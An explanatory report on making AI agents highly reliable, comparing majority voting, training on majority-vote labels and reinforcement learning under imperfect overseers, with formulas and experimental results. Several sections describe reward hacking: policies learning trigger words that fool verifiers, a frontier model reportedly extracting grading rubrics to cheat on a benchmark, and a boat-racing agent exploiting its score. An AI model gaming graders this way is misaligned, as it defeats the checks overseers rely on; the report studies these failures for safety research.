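The training slowdown is the extra work needed to learn a reward function and make the policy behave well in unfamiliar situations. He said he would be happy, for example, with a slowdown of 10% and an overseer that costs 1,000 times as much as the policy but judges only 0.01% of its actions. The total overhead is 10% + 0.01% × 1,000 = 20%.

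His stricter, longer-term aim was for the overhead to shrink towards zero percent of total cost as the underlying systems improved. Otherwise, developers who used the safer method would be at a disadvantage against those who skipped it.

In this budget, the overhead depends heavily on where the voting happens. If the overseer needs three copies for everything it does, its relative cost rises from 1,000 to 3,000 and the total overhead rises from 20% to 40%. If the finished policy needs three copies for every action, the overhead is 200% for as long as the policy is in use.

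### A million steps without an error

The most impressive result for plain voting comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER got all of them right.

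MAKER handles each move separately. It gives a language model the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and prompts it for the next move and the resulting position. It keeps sampling answers until one leads every other by $k$ votes. It discards answers that are very long or badly formatted, because the model's reasoning has often gone wrong by the time it writes one.

In the worst case, all wrong answers are the same. If the model gives the right answer with probability $p > 0.5$, the vote on one step succeeds with probability

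$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

To complete $s$ steps without error with probability $t$, the system needs a lead of

$$k_{\min} = \left\lceil\frac{\ln(t^{-1/s}-1)}{\ln\frac{1-p}{p}}\right\rceil$$

votes, and the expected cost is about

$$\frac{c\,s\,k_{\min}}{v\,(2p-1)},$$

where $c$ is the cost of one call and $v$ is the share of answers that MAKER does not discard. The table applies these formulas to the 20-disk puzzle, with a 95% chance of a perfect run and no discarded answers:

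| Failure rate per call | Lead needed | Average calls per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 votes | 3 |
| 1% | 4 votes | 4 |
| 10% | 8 votes | 10 |
| 40% | 42 votes | 210 |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the method can work with cheap models. At a 1% failure rate, a task a thousand times as long would need a lead of six votes instead of four. Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that got roughly one move in 1,000 wrong and would have made about a thousand mistakes without voting.

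The cost is low only if the steps are small. If each call produces 100 moves at a 1% failure rate per move, the formula gives about twice the total cost. At 1,000 moves per call, it gives about 17,000 times the cost, because two long answers are hardly ever both free of mistakes.

MAKER therefore needs a task that someone already knows how to split into small steps, and the model has to give the right answer to each step more often than any particular wrong one. The Towers of Hanoi fits these conditions unusually well because all the steps are alike, each has one correct answer, and the prompt contains the strategy. A short computer program can also solve the puzzle, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. Handling a customer's complaint does not come with a list of steps, and an early misunderstanding can leave the agents voting on the wrong question at every later step. Preliminary experiments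 in which the agents also voted on how to split up multiplication problems looked promising, but multiplication is still very different from office work.

Even in this uniform task, the errors were not fully independent. In two trial runs over the same 10,000 steps, no step failed both times. But in the full run, when the researchers included long and badly formatted answers, the first two votes were both wrong on far more steps than the one or two they expected by chance. One step took 18 rounds of voting, for no apparent reason. Discarding the long and badly formatted answers removed many of these double errors, and Meyerson and colleagues think this may have been essential.

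### How independent are different models?

Copies of one model share all their weights, so one might hope to get more independent votes by mixing models from different companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. Each model judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The number of independent votes that $k$ judges are worth is roughly

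$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi},$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The measured correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 2.6.

The panel got 72.0% of items right, while its best member got 71.8% and a simulated panel with independent errors got about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. Some of the answers counted as wrong may be defensible, because the reference answer was the majority view of 100 people and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. However, the panel was also worth only about two votes on a separate test, in which the judges chose the better of two responses.

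A majority vote can even do worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer. But models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so that option often won the vote.

Voting cannot select a correct answer that none of the models gives. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. Any system that picks one of their answers can therefore be at most 94.8% accurate on this test. With so few cases, the true rate of joint failure could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and a mistake in the answer key would also look like a joint failure. Still, a statistical model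 fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted a rate of only 2.3%, so measuring models two at a time can make a large panel look safer than it is.

Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied 15 models from five families, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity to determine whether it treated a claim as true. If two such readers accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, they both accept the same false claim with probability

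$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type of classifier, the joint error rate rose slightly. Gorbett and colleagues conclude that a checker's accuracy matters more than its model family.

That conclusion may not carry over to very reliable systems. The first term in the formula shrinks with the square of the error rate, but the second shrinks only in proportion to it. If two models each erred 1% of the time and the correlation stayed at 0.26, they would fail together on 0.27% of claims. This is 27 times the rate for independent errors, almost all of it due to the correlation. So the more reliable the models are, the more the benefit of a second one depends on whether it fails for different reasons.

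Models' errors also seem to stay correlated as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined several hundred models and found that more accurate ones were more likely to agree when both were wrong. Still, Chen found that a varied group of models did better than repeated samples from a single model when their quality was similar.

### What reinforcement learning does to error diversity

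RL can make a policy's answers more alike, which is good when the common answer is right but makes voting less useful when it is wrong. Rath (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, trained one version of a small model on school mathematics with GRPO and fine-tuned another on the model's own correct solutions. The GRPO version gave less varied answers than the fine-tuned one, even among the wrong answers. The size of the effect depends on the reward. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), models trained by RL to write code kept 88% of the original model's diversity, while those trained to follow instructions kept 99%. Models from a full training pipeline were less varied on average than models trained by RL alone.

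Models repeat their mistakes more when they reason at length before answering. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two models on five sets of problems each, with reasoning switched on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when reasoning was on. For the smaller model on one mathematics test, the probability rose from 38% to 51%.

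This did not make voting worse overall, because reasoning also cut by a factor of 2.7 the share of problems that the models usually got wrong. The experiment used the same weights in both conditions, so it isolates the effect of reasoning, not of RL training.

RL and voting may also fix many of the same failures. *Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that RL was much more likely to improve a model on problems where its wrong answers varied than on those where it kept making the same mistake. If this holds generally, the failures left after RL will be mostly those that voting can't fix either. Running three copies of a well-trained policy would still triple the cost but remove fewer failures than the simple formula predicts.

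### Rules for recurring mistakes

Some run-time methods target recurring mistakes without extra copies. In *FIRE*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) studied agents that carry out tasks on a computer's command line. They looked for points where the agents repeatedly went wrong and wrote rules that intervene there. For example, agents often started a server that shut down when their session ended. When an agent tries to finish with the server still tied to its session, a rule prompts it to relaunch the server separately and test it again. Both authors co-founded Failproof AI, which develops the software that runs these rules, so they have a financial interest in the results.

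They tested three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on 87 tasks, with two attempts at each:

| Model | Both attempts succeed, no rules | Both attempts succeed, with rules | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 50.6% | 54.0% | −5.2% |
| Terra | 55.2% | 60.9% | +0.9% |
| Sol | 64.4% | 73.6% | +47.7% |

Sol's rules cost more because they intervened on 81 of the 87 tasks, while Terra's intervened on 15. The gains are uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for the change in success per attempt includes zero for each model.

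A randomised test on the 14 tasks covered by Terra's rules gives better evidence that the content of the rules matters. The agent succeeded on 17 of 28 attempts with the real rules and on 10 of 28 with generic advice to review its work, given at the same moments. The difference is only borderline significant (p = 0.061), and the tasks came from the set Agarwal and Jain used to write the rules.

The rules can correct a mistake that every copy of a policy would make, often for much less than a second copy costs. But someone has to see the mistake first, so the rules offer little protection against a disaster that has never happened. They also fall far short of providing several nines of reliability. Even with its rules, Sol failed at least one of two attempts on more than a quarter of tasks.

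### Training on the majority answer

A developer can avoid holding a vote on every task by voting during training instead, so that the policy learns to give the majority's answer on its first attempt. *TTRL* (2025) calls this test-time reinforcement learning. For each question, the policy produces 64 answers, and the most common one becomes the label, though nobody checks whether it is true. Training then uses 32 of the answers, with a reward of 1 for each that matches the label and 0 for each that doesn't. The vote is the overseer here, so a policy that learns this way and then answers once per task counts as RL alone.

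Training can take a lot of compute, but the amount doesn't grow with use. Suppose a developer trains on 10,000 questions, going through them ten times and generating 64 answers per question each time. That takes 6.4 million calls, plus the compute to update the weights. A three-way vote at run time adds two calls per action, so the imaginary agent, which takes a million actions a day, would make 6.4 million extra calls in just over three days. *SelectTTRL* (2026) reduces the training compute by applying the same procedure to a selected subset of the questions.

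Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, compared training on majority answers with ordinary RL on true answers. They trained the same 4-billion-parameter model both ways and tested it on 500 competition problems, almost none of which had appeared in training. Majority labels raised single-answer accuracy by 23.7 percentage points, nearly as much as the 26.2 points from true labels. But the accuracy of a 64-answer vote rose only from 74.7% to 77.2%, compared with 84.5% with true labels. So training on majority answers mostly taught the model to give in one attempt the answers it could already find by voting.

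Wrong labels do surprisingly little damage. Wilson and colleagues attribute this to each training step combining many problems, 256 in their runs. True labels push the policy in a common direction, while wrong ones largely cancel out because they push it in many different directions. To test this, they reversed some correct rewards. Reversing about 30% at random did not change the expected direction of training. Reversing the same share by a consistent rule, based on answer length, turned it by more than 90 degrees, so it no longer pointed towards correct answers at all. They therefore expect majority labels to fail where the same misconception affects many problems, which is also where voting at run time fails.

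Repeated training on majority-vote answers to the same questions can entrench a mistake. Suppose a policy gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. A vote over 64 samples will pick the wrong answer more than nine times in ten, and each update based on that vote makes the right answer rarer, so a random failure can become systematic. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer earns rewards and gains a larger share of the next vote. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to catch this cycle early by tracking how dominant the leading answer is and how often it changes. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that close votes are another weak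 point, because a fresh set of samples may produce a different label.

The policy can also learn to give the same answer in every copy without solving the problem. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model trained on science questions ended up answering 0 to every problem. In one case, it correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. Since every copy answered 0, the reward was perfect. With GRPO, training can't recover from this by itself, because identical rewards produce advantages of zero.

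*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* addresses this problem by checking answers with external tools before rewarding them. This adds evidence that doesn't come from the copies themselves, but it works only for tasks whose answers tools can check.

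## Why might reinforcement learning make that cost unnecessary?

Training on majority answers still requires copies of the policy to vote, though only during training. Christiano suggested in 2016 that RL might not need voting at all, because a policy that maximises reward does not copy its overseer's occasional mistakes.

Suppose an overseer scores every action from 0 to 1, but 1% of the time it malfunctions and gives an arbitrary score. A terrible action that should score 0 then averages at most 0.01, and a good action that should score 1 averages at least 0.99, so a policy that maximises expected reward will never take the terrible action.

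A policy that learns by imitation has no such protection. If clerks close the wrong account in 1% of the demonstrations, a perfect imitator will also close the wrong account 1% of the time, because it is trained to match what the clerks do.

RL has an advantage here because it averages over many judgments. The overseer may misjudge any one rollout, but over thousands of rollouts good actions earn more reward on average than bad ones, much as the better option would win a very large vote. The developer needs those judgments only during training, and then runs a single copy of the policy.

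The argument works only for actions much worse than the alternatives. If errors can shift each expected reward by up to 0.01, they can reverse the order of two actions whose true rewards differ by less than 0.02. Christiano claimed only that an RL agent should avoid highly undesirable actions.

He also cautioned that if developers cannot solve the RL problem to arbitrary precision, the policy may always have a non-negligible chance of making a bad decision. Combining many calls to the policy could then make the chance of failure too large, so some form of voting would still be necessary.

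Christiano later funded a project to test this. *Announcing the Farlamp project* describes a plan to add overseer failures to a small amplification system, train it with RL, and see how the overall failure rate changes. The project ended before it produced any RL results. The best evidence now comes from theory and from experiments on language models.

### The best policy under a penalty

Developers often subtract a penalty when the policy moves away from the one it started as, for example to keep its text coherent. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Training then tries to maximise

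$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting policy, $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. As GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, explain, the best possible policy gives each output $y$ a probability proportional to

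$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

If every success earns $g$ more than every failure, the odds of failure change from their starting value by a simple factor:

$$\frac{\varepsilon^*}{1-\varepsilon^*}=\frac{\varepsilon_0}{1-\varepsilon_0}\times e^{-g/\beta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_0$ is the failure rate per task of the starting policy and $\varepsilon^*$ is that of the best policy. For a policy that starts by failing 10% of the time, with a reward gap of 1, the results are:

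| Penalty strength β | Factor applied to the odds of failure | Failure rate of the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.000045 | 5 in a million |
| 0.05 | 0.000000002 | 2 in 10 billion |

Each tenfold cut in failures requires $g/\beta$ to rise by only about 2.3. A β of about 0.045 would meet even the imaginary agent's strictest limit, one failure in 36.5 billion actions. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value, and some developers drop the penalty altogether. So if the overseer is accurate, the objective is strict enough for almost any purpose.

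The size of the reward gap matters as much as the penalty. If a mistake lowers the reward by only 0.01 and β is 0.1, the best policy still fails 9.1% of the time. Disasters can therefore persist if the reward gives them too little weight.

GX-Chen and colleagues also show that this kind of training does not change the relative probabilities of outputs with equal rewards. Suppose the overseer scores every failure as 0, and one failure in 1,000 wiped a database before training. Training will make failures rarer, but one in 1,000 of the remaining failures will still wipe a database.

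In theory, GRPO should do even better, because dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation widens the gap between success and failure as failures become rarer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) derives the best policy after each round of an idealised GRPO with unlimited rollouts. With a starting failure rate of 10% and β = 0.5, its formula gives a failure rate of 1.4 in 10,000 after one round and practically zero after two. But real training uses small groups, and once failures are rare, most groups contain none to learn from.

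*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) presents another, less optimistic theoretical model. It describes GRPO as a gradual process in which the effect of the reward fades faster than that of the penalty as failures become rare. With a small penalty, the failure rate in this model settles at a much higher level than the exact formula gives.

### Nearly optimal is not enough

These formulas describe the best possible policy, which training may not reach. A policy can be very close to the best one by the measure that training uses and still fail far more often than the best one does.

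When β = 0.1, the best policy fails five times in a million and scores 0.9895 on the full objective, which is reward minus penalty. A policy that fails once in 1,000 attempts, about 200 times as often, scores only about 0.0004 lower. That difference would be very hard to see on a noisy training curve. How much more training it takes to close the gap is a separate problem.

Christiano's capability amplification scheme illustrates his reservation. It could make 86,400 calls in a day, so one failure per 1,000 calls would mean about 86 failures a day. Even the best policy at β = 0.1 would have a 35% chance of at least one failure that day. A smaller β would solve the problem in principle, but only if training got close to the new optimum.

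### Random errors and repeated errors

Suppose the overseer gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, but flips 1% of its verdicts at random. The average reward is now 0.99 for a success and 0.01 for a failure, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.98. With β = 0.1 and a starting failure rate of 10%, the best policy fails about six times in a million instead of five.

A different overseer might also be wrong 1% of the time, but always on the same 1% of inputs. For example, it might misread one clause of the refund policy and reward the agent for refusing a legitimate refund. On those inputs the gap is −1, so training multiplies the odds of failure by about 22,000. A policy that failed on 10% of those inputs before training fails on 99.96% of them afterward, and its overall failure rate is about 1%.

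| Overseer's errors | Reward gap | Failure rate of the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5 in a million |
| 1% of verdicts flipped at random | 0.98 | 6 in a million |
| 10% flipped at random | 0.8 | 37 in a million |
| 40% flipped at random | 0.2 | 1.5% |
| Always wrong on 1% of inputs | 1 on most inputs, −1 on the rest | 1% |

The two overseers with a 1% error rate produce policies whose failure rates differ by a factor of about 1,600. Weakening the penalty would help with the random errors but not the repeated ones.

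On the misjudged inputs, RL is worse than imitation. An imitator that copies random mistakes from its demonstrations will usually get any given refund right, so voting can correct most of its errors. But the RL policy fails systematically on these inputs, and voting can't correct systematic errors.

### When learning reverses

Rad and colleagues summarise an overseer's accuracy with a quantity called Youden's index:

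$$J=\text{share of right answers accepted}-\text{share of wrong answers accepted}.$$

A perfect overseer has $J=1$, and one that ignores the answer has $J=0$. In their model of GRPO without a penalty, the failure rate $p$ on a task changes according to

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $J$ is positive, failures shrink towards zero. If it is zero, the policy drifts, and if it is negative, failures grow until they take over. Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors slow learning without changing where it ends. By their estimate, a $J$ of 0.5 roughly doubles the training needed, though their equations imply a larger slowdown once failures are rare if the overseer also rejects some right answers.

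They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs. They flipped the unit tests' verdicts at chosen rates, trained for 1,410 steps, and repeated each setting five times. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the 594 problems kept for testing.

| Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |
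| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicted. An overseer only slightly worse than a coin flip destroyed almost all of the model's ability. The experiment is weaker evidence for the claim that noisy training eventually catches up, because every noisy run was still behind when training stopped. It also provides little direct evidence about very low failure rates, since even the best model failed on about four problems in five.

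An average $J$ can also hide the problem with repeated errors. The overseer that flips 1% of its verdicts and the one that is always wrong on 1% of inputs both have an average $J$ of 0.98. Reliability depends on $J$ for each kind of input, because learning can reverse on one kind while it succeeds on all the others.

### How much noise can real training tolerate?

Some experiments suggest that RL can tolerate a lot of noise in its rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty verifiers. In one study, a Qwen model's score on a mathematics test rose from 4.8% to 72.0% even though the researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions. With accurate rewards, the score reached 75.9%.

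There are reasons not to rely too much on that result. A Llama model in the same study collapsed when only 30% of rewards were flipped, although $J$ was still 0.4. In another study, a Qwen mathematics model gained 21.4 percentage points on the same test when trained with random rewards, which contain no information about the right answers, compared with 29.1 points with true rewards. The model may have seen the test problems before, and researchers still disagree about the cause. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

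Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found a more basic problem. Earlier work had reported good results from training on labels that were supposedly all wrong, but some were right. After Zhu and Kang removed the correct labels, a model trained on the wrong ones did 8–10% worse on mathematics tests than one trained on clean data. Models that learned to write database queries from data with real human labelling errors were 5–12% less accurate.

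Gupta and Joshi argue that these findings are compatible because the errors differ. A random flip rewards a different mistake each time, while a wrong label in the answer key rewards the same wrong answer whenever the question comes up. Even so, with 10% of labels wrong, average accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. Unlike scattered mistakes in an answer key, a misreading that affects every refund of a certain type teaches the policy a general rule that it can apply to new questions.

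Real verifiers make both kinds of error. Gupta and Joshi report that programs that check mathematical answers mostly err by rejecting right answers in an unexpected format. Language-model judges more often accept wrong ones. In one study, the verifier's wrong rejections were strongly correlated (0.53) across eight rollouts of the same question, although this may be partly because some questions are harder than others. Averaging over rollouts, like voting, helps much less when errors are correlated.

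### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

An overseer can also make mistakes that depend more on the answer than on the question. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by training two small models to add and subtract decimals. With an accurate verifier, the models improved from about 20% of answers right to about 90%. The researchers then built specific flaws into the verifier and measured the true success rate during training.

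Wrong rejections did little lasting harm. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English. One of the two models learned to answer in Chinese, and the other added repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both models still learned arithmetic.

Wrong acceptances were much more harmful. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model added the word and mostly kept reasoning correctly, but it stopped improving early. When the accepted word was "python", the model began writing code and inventing its output. Gupta and Joshi report a final success rate of 0.6% for this model, compared with 85.6% under an accurate verifier.

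The outcome depended largely on how often the triggering behaviour appeared before training and whether answers containing it tended to be right. When those answers tended to be wrong, common triggers led to collapse, while rare ones usually disappeared before the policy could exploit them.

The verifier's initial error rate was a poor predictor of the trained policy's quality. One version accepted wrong answers slightly above or below the correct one. Egashira and colleagues then halved that range to cover only answers that were too high, or only those that were too low. The one-sided verifier made fewer mistakes at the start but produced a worse policy, probably because it pushed the model consistently in one direction.

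The formula for the best policy does not predict a collapse like the one with "python". Suppose 90% of a policy's answers are right at the start, and another 0.1% are wrong answers that the verifier always accepts. Both kinds earn a reward of 1, so their ratio stays the same, and the best policy fails about once in 900 attempts. That is far from a collapse, but it would rule out 99.99% reliability, however weak the penalty.

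The likely explanation is that a neural network learns general habits and can't set the probability of each output separately. At the start, an honest attempt at the sum earned a reward about one time in five, while writing the trigger word earned it every time. Training therefore reinforced the habit of writing the trigger word, and the model lost the ability to do the sum.

Using an accurate verifier at every tenth step was enough to fix most of the damage in runs that had stopped improving, but preventing collapse required using it at every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept producing the trigger alongside correct reasoning. If those checks had stopped, nothing in the reward would have kept the reasoning correct.

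The same thing happens with flaws that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that tended to accept answers that opened with a phrase typical of careful reasoning. After RL against that judge, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted only of the phrase "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

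### Frontier models and flawed scoring

Frontier models also exploit flawed scoring. According to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. It used various elaborate methods to get the grading rubric from the testing software.

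This case shows that a capable model can look for weaknesses in a grader and act on them. The scores came from a test, so they are not evidence that Opus 4.6 exploited its reward during training. But if a training environment had the same weakness, RL would reinforce every attempt that worked.

Cheating can also make it hard to tell how capable a model is. METR estimates how long a task can take a person before a model's success rate drops to a set level, such as 50%. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated attempts at cheating. METR did not consider any of these figures reliable.

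Models exploit better graders less often. Gupta and Joshi report that, in a study of agents using software tools, 13 frontier models exploited the graders in between 0% and 22.3% of cases. Strengthening the graders cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the share of tasks that agents completed. But 0.8% is still thousands of times higher than the failure rates that the formula gives with an accurate overseer.

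### A weaker penalty cuts both ways

Theorists recognised the difference between noisy and misleading rewards well before these experiments. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) discusses an agent trained on a boat-racing game that found it could score highly by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets, even though it lost every race. More data about its score would not have helped, because the score was consistently high for the wrong behaviour.

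They proved that an agent can do almost as badly as possible even if very few situations have a corrupted reward. In their example with $n$ risky situations, the agent's average loss approaches $1-1/n$ of the maximum reward, even if only two of those situations are corrupt. With 100 risky situations, that is 99%. This can happen because the agent seeks the highest reward it can observe, which may come from a corrupted situation.

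This is a problem for the plan to reach high reliability by weakening the penalty. Suppose a success earns 1, an ordinary failure earns 0, and a rare exploit earns 2, as circling the lagoon might. The starting policy fails in the ordinary way 10% of the time and uses the exploit once in a million attempts. At β = 0.1, the best policy uses the exploit about 2% of the time. At β = 0.05, ordinary failures almost disappear, but the best policy uses the exploit 99.8% of the time.

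A strong penalty would keep the exploit rare but leave many ordinary failures. Everitt and colleagues suggest a related compromise called quantilisation, in which the agent picks at random among actions that score well enough instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. This can help when good situations greatly outnumber corrupt ones. But it works by limiting how hard the agent optimises, and Christiano's argument requires the agent to optimise almost completely.

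### What the overseer has to get right

Christiano's argument therefore depends on a large reward gap between good and terrible actions, training that gets very close to the best policy, and random overseer errors. If all three conditions hold, the overseer can be much less reliable than the policy it trains. In the example above, an overseer that was wrong 10% of the time could produce a policy that failed only 37 times in a million.

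The requirement on repeated errors is far stricter. If the overseer consistently rewards the imaginary agent for deleting the company's records in some situation, the agent will learn to delete them there. To stay within the limit of one such loss in 36.5 billion actions, the agent would have to encounter those situations no more than about once in 36.5 billion actions.

This affects how a developer should spend money on oversight. Having three copies of the same overseer vote on each rollout mainly removes random errors, which RL already averages out. An overseer with different information, such as one that inspects the database instead of reading the agent's account of what it did, can remove errors that would otherwise recur.

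## How much training does each tenfold cut in failures take?

Even with a perfect overseer, RL can only correct failures that occur in training, and every improvement makes them rarer. If a policy fails at a rate of ε per rollout, developers see about one failure in every 1/ε rollouts. A sample of 1,000 rollouts contains about ten failures to learn from if the policy fails once in 100 attempts, but usually none if it fails once in 10,000.

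### Why the signal fades

Under GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward, a group without a failure teaches nothing, and a group of 16 contains at least one failure with probability $1-(1-\varepsilon)^{16}$:

| Failure rate per rollout | Rollouts per failure | Groups of 16 with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 81% |
| 1% | 100 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.6% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.16% |

The imaginary agent's strictest limit is one lost set of records in 36.5 billion actions. At that rate, training would have to simulate about a century of the agent's work to produce one example of this failure.

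The extra weight that GRPO gives rare failures only partly compensates for this. A single failure in a group of 16 gets an advantage of −3.9 whether the policy fails once in 100 attempts or once in a million, because the 16 rewards are the same in both cases.

The compensation would be greater with unlimited rollouts per group. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) shows that the gradient then contains the factor $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the success rate. When $p is near 100%, each tenfold cut in failures shrinks this factor about 3.2-fold. With groups of 16, each such cut shrinks the average signal per rollout tenfold once most groups contain no failure.

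The signal can also disappear while failures are still common. If a policy always passes some tasks and always fails the rest, no group contains both outcomes. *SEVA* (2026) trained a model to check factual claims. After 350 steps, the spread of rewards within groups had fallen to about 0.05, and the gradient was effectively zero.

### How quickly should the remaining error shrink?

The simplest case has one right action and one wrong one. The policy keeps an adjustable score for each and turns the scores into probabilities. If training follows the exact gradient of the average reward with learning rate $\eta$, the failure rate changes according to

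$$\frac{d\varepsilon}{dt}=-2\eta\,\varepsilon^2(1-\varepsilon)^2.$$

One factor of ε appears because failures are rare, and the other because changing a score has little effect on a probability already close to zero. For small ε, the solution is close to $1/(2\eta t)$, so each tenfold cut in failures takes ten times as much total training.

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves that this $1/t$ rate holds much more generally. It also proves a matching lower bound, so this method can improve on the rate by at most a constant factor. The paper assumes that the policy has a separate score for every action in every situation, that training covers all the situations, and that every update uses the exact gradient. Real training has to estimate the gradient from a limited number of rollouts. On the other hand, a neural network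 shares its weights across situations, so correcting one mistake may correct many others.

Mei and colleagues found much faster convergence when the objective includes an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping several actions likely. The distance to the best policy under this objective then shrinks exponentially, so each tenfold cut in that distance takes the same number of steps. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) extends this result to any constant step size below a certain limit. However, that best policy still takes bad actions some of the time, as does the best policy under a KL penalty. To reduce failures further, the developer eventually has to weaken the bonus.

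Suk and Duan (2025), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, derive an exponential rate for pass-or-fail rewards without using a bonus. This rate requires updates that don't shrink with the gradient and that keep pointing in a direction that clearly separates successes from failures. If the updates are too large, the success rate can fall to zero even when every update points in the right direction.

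When Suk and Duan treat an answer as a sequence of tokens, their guarantee requires a stricter limit on step size. The safe step size shrinks roughly in proportion to the failure rate until failures are very rare, so the rate over that range is again $1/t$. GRPO's steps shrink more slowly, so they become too large as success approaches 100%. Suk and Duan suggest this may be why training often stalls short of 100%.

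Even if the failure rate falls exponentially with the number of updates, each tenfold cut takes more rollouts than the last. The theory assumes that developers know the average gradient, but in practice they have to estimate it. Suppose they need 100 failures to estimate it well enough for one update. That takes about 10,000 rollouts at a failure rate of 1% and a million at 0.01%. The number of updates per tenfold cut may stay the same, but after each cut, an update needs ten times as many rollouts.

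### What do measured curves show?

The largest published test of how RL performance grows with compute is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total and fitted an S-shaped curve to the success rate on held-out problems:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $C$ is compute, $R_0$ is the starting success rate, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and $B$ determines how steeply the curve rises. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the data up to 50,000 hours closely predicted the rest of the run. The fitted ceiling was 64.5%, and the fitted $B$ was 1.70.

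At high compute, the gap between the success rate and its ceiling shrinks in proportion to $C^{-B}$. Cutting that gap tenfold would take only about 3.9 times as much compute. But the failure rate would level off at 35.5%, so if this curve holds, no amount of further training would reach 90% success.

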